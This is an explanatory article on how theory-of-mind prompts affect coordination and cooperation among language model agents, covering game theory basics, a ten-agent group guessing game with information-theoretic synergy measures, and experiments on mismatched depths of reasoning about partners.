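# Theory-of-mind prompting and its mixed effects on cooperation among language model agents

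## What a theory-of-mind prompt is and what counts as cooperation

A theory-of-mind prompt is a few sentences added to an AI agent's instructions that require it to consider, before acting, what other agents know, want or are likely to do. The model and its tools stay the same. Researchers have tried such prompts in guessing games, in economic games and, in 2026, on teams of agents that write scientific reports, and the effects have ranged from clear to barely detectable. These results need to be compared carefully because "cooperation" has meant different things in different experiments.

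A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. This lets it answer questions, hold a conversation or write code. The text given to the model is its prompt, which can include the task, the rules, the history so far and advice on how to do the work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A language model becomes an agent when a surrounding program builds its prompts, carries out the actions it writes down, such as running code or sending a message, and puts the results into the next prompt. Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system. The agents are often copies of a single model, in which case they differ only because of their prompts,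 their histories and chance.

### Theory of mind, and a prompt for it

In a study of what chimpanzees understand about others, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. In research on language models, the term usually means the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict what those others will do. Applying the term to a model implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

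A theory-of-mind prompt instructs an agent to reason about what other agents think or will do, without changing the model or its tools. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used one in a game where a group's guesses must add up to a hidden number. The prompt told each agent to "think through step-by-step what others might guess" and consider whether others were tending high or low. Other researchers split the instruction into two questions. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2024) had the model predict its partner's next move, then included that prediction in a second question asking which move would be best for the model itself. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used much the same method in *Playing repeated games with large language models* and called it social chain-of-thought.

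### Four things it is easy to mistake for one

Suppose agents A and B play ten rounds of a game. In each round, each agent must pick football or ballet without talking to the other, and they earn points only if they pick the same event. A prefers football and B prefers ballet. Here are five possible additions to A's prompt.

| Kind of instruction | Example for agent A |
|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind prompt | Before you choose, work out which event B expects you to pick and which one B will pick. |
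| Step-by-step reasoning | Think step by step before you choose. |
| Persona | You are Marta, a patient retired teacher who follows the local football club. |
| Belief scaffold | Write down what you now believe about B's habits. You will see these notes again next round. |
| Request to be cooperative | Be a good partner and aim for the best result for both of you. |

A prompt to reason step by step does not specify what to reason about, so agent A may only add up its own points and never consider B. An agent with a theory-of-mind prompt will also tend to write more before it chooses, so any improvement might come from the extra writing rather than from thinking about B. A fair test therefore needs a condition with a general reasoning prompt, which Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) included in their economic games in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for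 Science Workflows*. Akata and colleagues point out that some models now reason step by step by default. For those models, the general instruction probably adds little.

A persona is a short invented identity. It can change what A picks (Marta likes football) without giving A any information about B. Riedl gave one agent the identity of a Serbian quantum computing engineer who is fond of classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt in that experiment kept the personas and added instructions to reason step by step, think about the other agents, and adapt one's own guess to complement the group. Riedl also ran groups with personas alone, so the personas by themselves cannot explain the difference between those two conditions. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three added instructions, and the instruction to complement the group is itself close to a request for coordination.

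A belief scaffold is a required step in which an agent writes down its beliefs about the world or its partners, and the surrounding program then feeds the text back to it. This changes the procedure as well as the instruction. In round six, for example, an agent can read its earlier notes instead of reconstructing them from the raw history. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar method, Kim and colleagues' thought-tracing, in which the model writes several hypotheses about what someone believes and reweighs them against each action the person takes. The two-question prompts of Riemer and Akata are a borderline case, since a written prediction feeds into the next question. They fit better with theory-of-mind prompts because the model carries forward only a guess about one move.

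A theory-of-mind prompt asks an agent to think about another agent but, unlike a request to be cooperative, doesn't change its goal. If agent A works out that agent B always goes to the ballet, A can use this to meet B there. In a different game, A could use the same kind of insight to take advantage of B, and how much this matters depends on the payoffs.

### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

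In a coordination problem, agents want the same outcome but must match or complement one another's choices to reach it. A standard example is the football-or-ballet game, which economists call the Battle of the Sexes. It includes a little conflict, because both agents want to meet and disagree only about where. Akata and colleagues used these points, with A's listed first and B's second.

| | B picks football | B picks ballet |
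|---|---|---|
| A picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| A picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents going to the football is a Nash equilibrium, because A would fall from 10 points to 0 by switching and B would fall from 7 to 0. Both going to the ballet is another, for the same reason. A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. Both meetings are also Pareto optima, since one agent would lose 3 points if they moved from one event to the other. Going to different events is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Pareto optimum, because either agent could gain by switching and both would be better off meeting at either event.

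Suppose A plays a single round and cares only about its own points. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B picks football. Football is then worth 10*q* points to A on average, and ballet is worth 7(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 7/17, or about 41%, so A should pick football above that and ballet below it. Because A's best choice depends on its prediction of B, a prompt that improves the prediction can improve the choice without making A less selfish.

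Agents in this game score poorly if they don't predict each other's choices. The game has one more Nash equilibrium, in which each agent picks at random, choosing its preferred event with probability 10/17. Agents who play this way meet in only 48% of rounds and average about 4.1 points each, well below the 7 that even the less favoured agent gets from a meeting. Agents can also miss each other because they predict wrongly. If A expects B to insist on ballet while B expects A to insist on football, both give way and they end up at different events. It therefore matters how deeply each agent reasons about the other's reasoning.

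A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent can cooperate with the other or defect, meaning betray it for private gain. Akata and colleagues used these points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

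Let *q* be the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating earns A an average of 8*q* points, and defecting earns 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 5*q*. Defecting therefore earns 5 − 3*q* more points than cooperating, which is between 2 and 5 points because *q* lies between 0 and 1. With a better prediction of B's choice, A can estimate its own score more accurately, but its best choice is still to defect.

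Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal, because both agents would get 8 points instead of 5 if both cooperated. The two lopsided outcomes are Pareto optimal, since any change would leave the agent with 10 points worse off. A Pareto optimal outcome can therefore be unfair.

Akata and colleagues came close to testing this logic directly in a ten-round version of the game. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that its partner would defect once and cooperate in every other round. The forecast was accurate, and GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its own points.

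The argument assumes that the agents are self-interested and that they meet once or for a known number of rounds. When the number of rounds is unknown, a partner can later reward cooperation and punish betrayal, so predicting the partner's reaction can make cooperation the better choice. Language models also do not reliably act out of self-interest. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) found that GPT-4 could choose to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when the surrounding story was about friends sharing something. Its written reasoning gave the lack of a second round as a reason to cooperate, because there would be no chance to repair the friendship. A theory-of-mind prompt might raise cooperation in a similar way, by bringing the partner's interests into the text that shapes the answer. It would then work mostly as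 a mild request to be nice rather than by improving prediction.

### What the studies measure

Kumar and colleagues define cooperation as a willingness to bear personal costs to benefit a group. By that standard, an agent A that goes to the ballet because it expects B there has not cooperated, since it has only chosen 7 points over 0. Much writing on AI agents also uses the word for this kind of matching and for teamwork that turns out well, so it helps to distinguish the three outcomes.

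The pattern of coordination is whether the agents' choices match, complement one another or settle into steady roles. Akata and colleagues, for example, counted how often both players picked the same option. The cooperativeness of choices is how much an agent gives up for the group, such as the share of rounds in which it cooperates or the amount it pays into a common fund. Kumar and colleagues measured the quality of the finished work by scoring scientific reports for completeness (how many of seven standard sections had real content), for rigour and presentation, and for accuracy against known facts about the data. In a simple game, the nearest equivalent to this quality is the final score or the success rate.

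Agents can coordinate better without succeeding more often. They may settle into stable, complementary roles while their guesses still add up to the wrong number. In Riedl's game, the theory-of-mind prompt changed how the agents' guesses fitted together but did not significantly change how often groups succeeded.

More cooperative choices don't necessarily lead to higher scores either. When people played the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, the predict-first prompt slightly raised the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, but people's average scores did not measurably change. This is possible because a player gains 3 points by moving from joint defection to joint cooperation but loses 5 in a single round of cooperating with a defector.

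Agents that cooperate can still produce poor work. For example, two agents can share a computing budget generously and then both run the wrong statistical test. Among the 41 models that Kumar and colleagues compared, those that took more from a common pool in one of the games wrote reports with higher quality scores but lower accuracy. This is a correlation between models, not evidence about prompts, but it shows that greed in a game can be a poor guide to the standard of a report.

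Some measures also mix coordination with cooperation. In one of Kumar's games, ten agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and every agent earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If all choose 10, each earns 10 and no agent can gain by lowering its effort, so the best outcome for the group is also a Nash equilibrium. Agents that reach it have coordinated without sacrificing anything. The main analysis pools this game with social dilemmas and measures how close agents come to the Pareto optimum, so an average improvement could come from better coordination or from more cooperation.

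### From question tests to teams of agents

Theory-of-mind prompting began as a way to raise scores on reading questions. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) gave models 16 very short stories and asked what a character believes. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and her sister moves them while she is out. GPT-4's accuracy rose from nearly 80% to 100% when the prompt included two worked examples and the words "Let's think step by step"; people scored 87%. The worked examples were false-belief stories much like the test items, which must have made the task easier. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that worked examples generally help on such tests, but it also cites a comparison of ten models in which step-by-step instructions without examples did not improve performance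 and sometimes harmed it. Researchers began applying the idea to games within weeks of Moghaddam and Honey's paper. In the 2023 preprint of Akata's study, GPT-4 predicted its partner's move before making its own. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) passed a predicted move from one model call to the next, so that the model could reason about an opponent who was reasoning about it. Riedl then applied the idea to groups of ten agents who could not see one another's guesses, and Kumar and colleagues applied it to chains of four teams that analyse a dataset and write it up on a shared budget.

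## A group guessing game in which the prompt changed coordination but not the success rate

The game in this experiment comes from a psychology study, *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011). Each player submitted a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. Players could not talk or see each other's numbers. After each round, everyone received the same feedback about the total and could change their number for the next round. Roberts and Goldstone called the game Group Binary Search, after the standard way to find an unknown number, which is to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. They wanted to study groups whose members have nothing to gain at one another's expense, so all players win or lose together. This makes the game a coordination problem, and it cannot show whether anyone would make a sacrifice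 for the group.

Riedl gave the game to groups of ten agents, all copies of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since replaced. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low, and they did not know the size of their group. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

### Why ten identical agents get stuck

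On a web page about the project, Riedl uses a target of 55 to show why the game is hard. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so agents who all guess the same number can never reach 55.

Binary search leads them into this trap. Suppose all ten start at 25, for a total of 250. That is too high, and so are their next guesses of 12 and 6, which give 120 and 60. They then try 3, 4 and 5, which are all too low. Each agent has now learned that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. Riedl simulated groups that follow this kind of rule exactly and found that they solve the game only when the target is divisible by the size of the group. Otherwise they swing between too high and too low.

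Only a mixture of guesses works, such as five 5s and five 6s. The agents could produce one without thinking about one another. If each agent tossed a coin to choose between 5 and 6, exactly five would choose 6 in 252 of the 1,024 possible cases, or about 25% of rounds, so the group would need about four rounds on average. With a target of 51, exactly one agent must choose 6, and coin tossing would work only about 1% of the time.

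In 7,150 pilot games with GPT-4.1, Riedl varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5. Each additional group member cut the odds by about 8%. Riedl used ten agents and a temperature of 1 in the main experiment.

### Three prompts

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game, listed the agent's past guesses with the feedback, and told the agent to start with binary search. The persona condition put a persona before the same text. Each group drew ten personas from a library of twenty, and Riedl found no sign that the choice or variety of personas mattered.

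The third prompt kept the personas and added the instructions to think about the other agents and complement the group, but only "as a secondary approach". Agents still had to start with binary search. These instructions conflict, because binary search makes the agents alike while complementing the group requires them to differ.

The agents did write about one another. One in the third condition expected clever teammates to "flank" its guess of 9 with 8 and 10 to "box in this mystery number". This plan makes little sense when the guesses are added up, though it would be a good one if each player were separately trying to hit the number. An agent can evidently follow an instruction to think about others and still misunderstand how their choices combine with its own.

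### Measuring synergy and redundancy

A success rate can't show whether ten agents are adjusting to one another or just getting lucky. Riedl therefore measured how well the agents' current guesses predict what the group does next. The basic tool is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Both are measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, so anything that reveals the result carries 1 bit of information about it.

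Two agents can carry information about the group's future in several ways. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide it up:

I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + information unique to A + information unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is information that each agent carries on its own. If A and B always guess the same number, you can predict the next total as well from one of them as from both. Synergy is information that they carry only together. Suppose A and B each move up or down at random, and the next total lands near the target only if they move in opposite directions. Neither move alone helps you predict the result, but the two together determine it.

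Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for these four quantities, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy. The amount of synergy they find depends partly on that choice. Riedl checked the main results with two definitions.

To prepare the data, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. With ten agents and a target of 55, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 8 becomes +2.5. The group's error is its total minus the target. Riedl then reduced all these numbers to "high" or "low", because a short game has too few rounds to support finer distinctions.

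The first test, called the practical criterion, compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual agents predict it:

S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

Here V(t) is the group's error in round *t*, Xₖ(t) is agent *k*'s deviation from its equal share, and the sum runs over all ten agents. A positive score means the group as a whole carries more predictive information than the sum of what its members carry separately, which Riedl calls emergence. But a negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because redundancy lowers the score. If ten identical agents alternate between 5 and 6 forever, the group's error predicts its next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Each agent's deviation also predicts that value perfectly, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

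A second test, emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their joint state in the next round. The result is the median over all pairs in the group.

The last two measures use three agents at a time:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t), Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂(i, j), I₂(i, k), I₂(j, k))

I₃ measures how much three agents together predict about the group's next error. I₂ measures the same for two of them, so G₃ is how much the third agent adds to the best pair. Riedl again takes the median, now over all sets of three. Riedl interprets a high I₃ as meaning that the agents have organised their behaviour around the shared target, and a positive G₃ as meaning that no pair contains all the predictive information in the three together.

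### What changed in the GPT-4.1 groups

The theory-of-mind prompt most clearly affected I₃, which was significantly higher with the prompt than in the plain or persona conditions (p < 0.001 for both). Riedl and Rosas later rescaled I₃ into a measure they call total stability, which was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona groups and well above zero in the groups given the prompt. They suggest that the prompt moved groups from a chaotic regime to a stable one.

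The agents also took on more distinct roles. Riedl tested this by fitting three statistical models to each group's guesses. The simplest allows only for differences between rounds, the next also lets each agent have its own typical level, and the last also lets each agent change at its own rate. A group counts as differentiated if one of the two richer models fits significantly better. More groups were differentiated with personas than without, and still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. This test doesn't depend on reducing guesses to high and low, so it is separate evidence that the prompt affected how the guesses fitted together.

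But a group can be stable in this sense and still coordinate badly. The ten agents who alternate forever between 5 and 6 would score a full bit on I₃, the maximum possible with two levels, because any three of them predict the next error perfectly. In Riedl's data, groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, mostly swung back and forth and failed, yet 15.8% of them had a significant I₃, compared with 2% of GPT-4.1 groups. A higher I₃ means that a group has become more predictable, which could be because its members complement one another or because they are stuck. The extra differentiation in the GPT-4.1 groups favours the first explanation, though agents who guess at different levels can still swing up and down together.

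The synergy measures also fit poorly with a simple story of better teamwork. G₃ was lower with the theory-of-mind prompt than with the plain prompt (p = 0.036), and no different from the persona condition. The emergence capacity test gave a similar picture:

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups passing the emergence capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
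| Same test with a stricter definition of redundancy | 22% | 26% | 12% |

When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the plain and persona groups still showed emergence capacity clearly above zero, but the groups with the theory-of-mind prompt did not (p = 0.991). On the practical criterion, all three conditions were above zero, though the evidence was weakest with the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02). The project page describes both measures as significantly elevated in the theory-of-mind condition, which appears to conflict with the paper's appendix.

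Riedl's theory allows for such a drop. Synergy and redundancy compete, because information that every agent already carries can't also be information that only the group carries. If the prompt makes agents follow the shared target more closely, redundancy should rise and may displace some synergy. On this account, the groups traded unneeded synergy for alignment they needed, so they should have solved more games.

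### Success

The overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With 200 groups in each condition, and assuming that about half of all groups succeed, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 percentage points between two conditions. The result therefore rules out a dramatic improvement, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points.

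Riedl then asked whether the pattern of coordination was related to success. This is hard to test because a game ends as soon as the group hits the target. Groups that fail play more rounds and have more time to develop complicated patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy only over the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had already finished by then, so Riedl gave extra weight to the remaining groups whose targets made an early finish likely.

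Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). In this kind of model, a one-unit increase in redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Synergy was thus a better sign of success in groups with more redundancy, and redundancy was a better sign in groups with more synergy. This fits the idea that a good team needs both a common aim and different contributions, but it is still a correlation. Riedl assigned prompts to groups at random but could not assign synergy, so some other feature of a group might produce both the combination of synergy and redundancy and the success.

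A further analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the chance of success by about 3 percentage points through its effect on early synergy (0.034, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.07, p = 0.053). The main text calls this result marginal, while the appendix calls it significant. The prompt could help through synergy without improving success overall if it also did harm in another way, for example by distracting agents from the feedback. The estimate also seems to conflict with the emergence capacity results, where synergy was less common with the prompt. This may be because the analysis used the first ten rounds instead of whole games, but then an already borderline result depends on one more analytical choice.

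### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models. Their success rates were:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Success rates differed between conditions, but mostly because of the personas (invented identities). Riedl ran 100 groups per condition for each of the three larger models. Across those models, 164 of 300 plain groups succeeded (55%), compared with 205 of 300 persona groups (68%). A standard test of two proportions puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about one in a thousand. Adding theory-of-mind instructions to the personas lowered the total to 190 of 300 (63%), a drop small enough to be chance. Groups with both still succeeded more often than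 plain groups, but personas alone gave at least as large an improvement.

The prompt's effect on roles carried over to these three models. In Gemini, for example, the share of groups with differentiated agents rose from 64% with the plain prompt to 77% with personas and 86% with the theory-of-mind prompt, but the success rate did not rise between the last two.

Llama 3.1 8B rarely succeeded in any condition. Its agents kept overshooting and then overcorrecting. The main text reports that groups with the theory-of-mind prompt did significantly worse than plain groups (p = 0.007), and suggests that the model is too weak to follow the instruction. But the percentages imply 200 groups per condition, with 21 successes for the plain prompt and 11 for the theory-of-mind prompt. The usual test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published 0.007 matches a comparison between the theory-of-mind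 groups and the persona groups, which had 28 successes. So there is good evidence that adding the theory-of-mind instructions to personas hurt this model, but only weak evidence that it did worse with both than with the plain prompt.

Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed in a more unusual way. It writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in this game it often could not stop. This happened once the feedback no longer fitted a simple binary search. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, the model would note that guesses must be whole numbers, conclude that something was wrong and reread the instructions, rather than infer that the other agents had changed their guesses. At other times it worked out the midpoint, adjusted it to account for the other agents, found that the result was no longer the midpoint, and started again.

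Some of the loops came from attempts to model the other agents. Qwen3 might suppose that the others were at 8 and conclude that it should guess 9, then add that it didn't know. Or it might treat the others' guesses as constant to make the problem manageable. It often recognised that the group was oscillating. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and argues that the model got stuck because it had no way to find out what the others would do and no rule for when to stop trying, not because its reasoning was faulty.

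Riedl's remedy was to add a line to the Qwen3 prompts telling any agent that found itself re-evaluating its guess more than once to repeat its last guess. This made the model more reliable, but it may also have changed how the groups coordinated. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models in the same game and found that the models changed their guesses far too often. In games where players learned the exact size of the error, 19% of people in large groups kept one number for the whole game, but no language model agent did. Keeping one number gives the other players less to adjust to. The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model to repeat its guesses, and groups often solved the most games when their agents did so some of the time but not always. Telling agents to repeat a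 guess could therefore help a group for reasons other than preventing endless reasoning. All three Qwen3 conditions included the line, so they can be compared with one another but not with the other models.

### Was it thinking about others that made the difference?

No group in Riedl's design received the theory-of-mind instructions without personas. Comparing the second and third conditions shows what the instructions add for agents that already have personas, but the instructions might do nothing for agents without them. Personas give identical copies of a model different starting points, which makes it easier for an agent to complement the group when told to.

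The instruction to complement the group also nearly gives away the solution, which is that guesses must differ. This hint might lead agents to take up different positions without usefully predicting the others' behavior. To separate the effect of the hint from that of prediction, researchers could tell some groups only to predict the others' guesses, and tell different groups only to avoid guessing what everyone else is likely to guess.

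Maini and colleagues tested something close to the missing condition. They gave agents no personas but told them to develop a consistent role in how strongly they react to feedback, and to make it different from the others' roles. For example, an agent should react less if the others seemed to overreact. These agents also learned the group's exact total after each round. The table shows the average number of rounds that groups of two or three agents needed, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds.

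| Model | Feedback | Standard prompt | With advice on roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Too high or too low | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Exact error | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Too high or too low | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Exact error | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Too high or too low | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | Exact error | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Groups were slower with the advice in five of the six cases. The differences are modest compared with the variation between groups, and Maini and colleagues conclude only that the advice had no systematic effect. The test was also a hard one for the idea, because the models had to answer at once, without first reasoning in writing, and small groups may have little use for roles. Roberts and Goldstone found that large groups of people solved the game faster when members differed more in how strongly they reacted, but small groups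 did not. Even so, the result does not support the view that hinting at complementary roles is enough.

The theory-of-mind prompt also told agents to think step by step, so general reasoning could also explain its effects. Maini and colleagues tested that instruction without any mention of other players and found large, inconsistent effects. With high-or-low feedback in groups of four to seven, DeepSeek-V3 went from solving 48% of games to solving all of them. In groups of ten or more, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 40% to 10%. Riedl's plain and persona prompts also left agents free to write before giving their final guess, which weakens this explanation. Still, a short instruction about how to reason can change results in this game by more than the theory-of-mind prompt did.

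Psychologists disagree about how much theory of mind even people need for the game. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* argues that groups rely on it to take on complementary roles, because each member has to infer what the others are thinking. Roberts and Goldstone's simulations suggest that much simpler behaviour can be enough. They wrote programs that move towards the target in steps of a fixed size and tend to take smaller steps only after the feedback flips between too high and too low. With high-or-low feedback, groups of these programs needed 10.3 rounds on average, while people needed 10.5. The programs had no beliefs about one another, so they avoided a problem Qwen3 ran into, which was deciding how far its teammates were trying to predict it.

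## When agents reason about each other to different depths

An agent that tries to predict its teammates has to decide how deeply they are reasoning about it. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) represent this depth as a number, the order of theory of mind, in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. They found that two agents with incompatible orders can do worse than agents that choose at random.

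### Orders of theory of mind

Mu and colleagues study pairs of agents who share every reward, so their tasks are coordination problems. Q(s, a, b) is the total reward the pair can expect if, in situation *s*, the agent does *a* and its partner does *b*. "Argmax" means the action that maximizes this value.

- **Order 0:** choose argmaxₐ Q(s, a), treating the partner as part of the surroundings.
- **Order 1:** choose argmaxₐ Q(s, a, b₀), where b₀ is what an order-0 partner would do.
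- **Order 2:** choose argmaxₐ Q(s, a, b₁), where b₁ is what an order-1 partner would do.

In general, an agent of order *k* gives the best reply to a partner of order *k* − 1. Two agents are aligned if their orders differ by exactly one, because the higher-order agent then predicts the other correctly. They are aligned even if the lower-order agent is wrong about its partner or makes no prediction.

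The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its choices nearly deterministic. For each order, the surrounding program led the model through the reasoning in stages. For an order-2 agent, the model first worked out what an order-0 agent would do, then how an order-1 partner would reply, and finally what the agent itself should choose. An ordinary theory-of-mind prompt, by contrast, leaves the depth of reasoning to the model.

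### Two agents that must choose differently

In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B at the same time. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose an order-0 agent picks A. An order-1 agent expects A and picks B, and an order-2 agent expects B and picks A. These choices predict the result for every pair. Each game lasts 15 rounds, so the maximum score is 75.

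| Orders | Choices | Prediction | Points, remembering one round | Points, longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | A, B | Succeed | 75 | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | B, A | Succeed | 75 | 75 |
| 0 and 0 | A, A | Fail | 0 | 11.7 |
| 0 and 2 | A, A | Fail | 0 | 16 or 22, depending on who is Player 1 |
| 1 and 1 | B, B | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | A, A | Fail | 0 | 12.3 |

The failures last because both agents react to them in the same way. Every game began as if both agents had just chosen the same option, say A. An agent with one round of memory saw only its partner's last choice. An order-0 agent sees A and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two order-1 agents therefore both stay in every round, each expecting the other to switch, while two order-0 agents both switch in every round.

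With the longer memory, agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option. Pairs that kept switching together had nearly equal counts, which gave the model no clear reason to prefer either option, so a chance difference could lead the two agents to choose differently. When two order-1 agents were paired, neither ever switched, so their counts stayed lopsided and they remained stuck on their original choices.

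Two agents that tossed coins instead of reasoning would choose differently from each other half the time and average 37.5 points in this game, more than any pair with misaligned reasoning depths scored.

The rule that orders must differ by one is partly a product of testing only three orders. With two options, a pair succeeds when one agent's order is odd and the other's is even. An order-3 agent would pick B, so it would succeed with an order-0 partner even though their orders differ by three.

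The pattern also held in tasks with more varied moves. In two navigation tasks, each agent had to cross a small grid to its own target without colliding or swapping places with the other. In the narrower grid, one agent had to back away from its target to let the other pass. In Overcooked, a cooking game, two agents shared a symmetrical kitchen and had to make and deliver onion soup. The table gives the range of average completion times in steps, with unfinished runs counted at the step limit.

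| Task | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider grid | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 | 30 |
| Narrower grid | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 | 30 |
| Overcooked | 43.8–51 | 83.5–100 | 100 |

The differences are very large, and each average comes from 30 runs. But all the results come from one model, and the tasks were symmetrical enough that two agents reasoning alike would interfere with each other.

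### An agent that estimates its partner's order

An agent usually can't know its partner's order in advance. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that estimates it from past prediction errors. The simpler version uses a method called follow-the-leader:

1. Set up three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and give each an error count of zero.
2. In each round, work out what each imaginary partner would do.
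3. Adopt the prediction of the one with the fewest errors so far.
4. Choose the action that fits this prediction best.
5. Watch what the real partner does, and add one to the error count of every imaginary partner that got it wrong.

Suppose the adaptive agent meets an order-1 partner after a round in which both chose A. All three error counts are zero, and we assume the agent breaks ties in favour of order 0. It predicts that its partner will switch to B, so it stays at A. The partner also stays, and they score nothing. The order-0 and order-2 predictions were both wrong, so the agent now follows the order-1 prediction. It expects A, picks B and succeeds in the remaining 14 rounds, for a total of 70 points, the same score as in the experiment. With partners of order 0 or 2, the agent's first guess already leads to the right choice, and it scored the full 75.

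It also did well elsewhere. With partners of fixed order, it averaged 5.9 to 7.8 steps in the wider grid, 7.0 to 10.5 in the narrower one, and 43.5 to 52.2 in Overcooked. In another Overcooked test with mixed partners, some of them not language models, it averaged 48 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order and 49 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

But two follow-the-leader agents playing each other scored 0 because they learn the same thing at the same time. Both begin by staying at A, conclude that the other is of order 1, and switch to B. This makes the order-1 prediction wrong, which makes all three error counts equal again, and the cycle repeats.

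The second version of the adaptive agent, called Hedge, avoids most of this trouble by choosing at random which imaginary partner to follow. It gives each one a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after every error, and is more likely to choose a partner with more weight. In the first round, each agent has a two-thirds chance of staying and a one-third chance of switching, so two Hedge agents choose differently 44% of the time. After that, all three imaginary partners make the same prediction and the pair stays coordinated. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points with one round of memory and 64 with longer memory. Hedge still scored 70 to 73 with partners of fixed order, so choosing at random did little harm there.

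### When depth matters less

Mu and colleagues argue that alignment matters most when few of an agent's actions fit its partner's and when agents choose rationally. To test this, they added a third option, C, and raised the temperature to 0.9. With these changes, misaligned pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and aligned pairs scored between 46.5 and 74.

The third option makes mistakes less harmful because, whatever the partner chooses, two of the three options now fit, and random choices would average 50 points. The third option also makes prediction harder, since an agent that expects A can reply with either B or C. With one round of memory, an aligned pair of orders 1 and 2 scored only 46.5 when the order-1 agent was Player 1, which is no better than chance. Because the number of options and the temperature changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

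### Giving every agent the same instruction

Two agents with the same order are never aligned. This is a problem for theory-of-mind prompts because designers often give every agent the same prompt. In the two-option game with longer memory, two order-0 agents averaged 11.7 points. The score rose to 75 when one agent was made to predict the other, but fell to 0 when both were.

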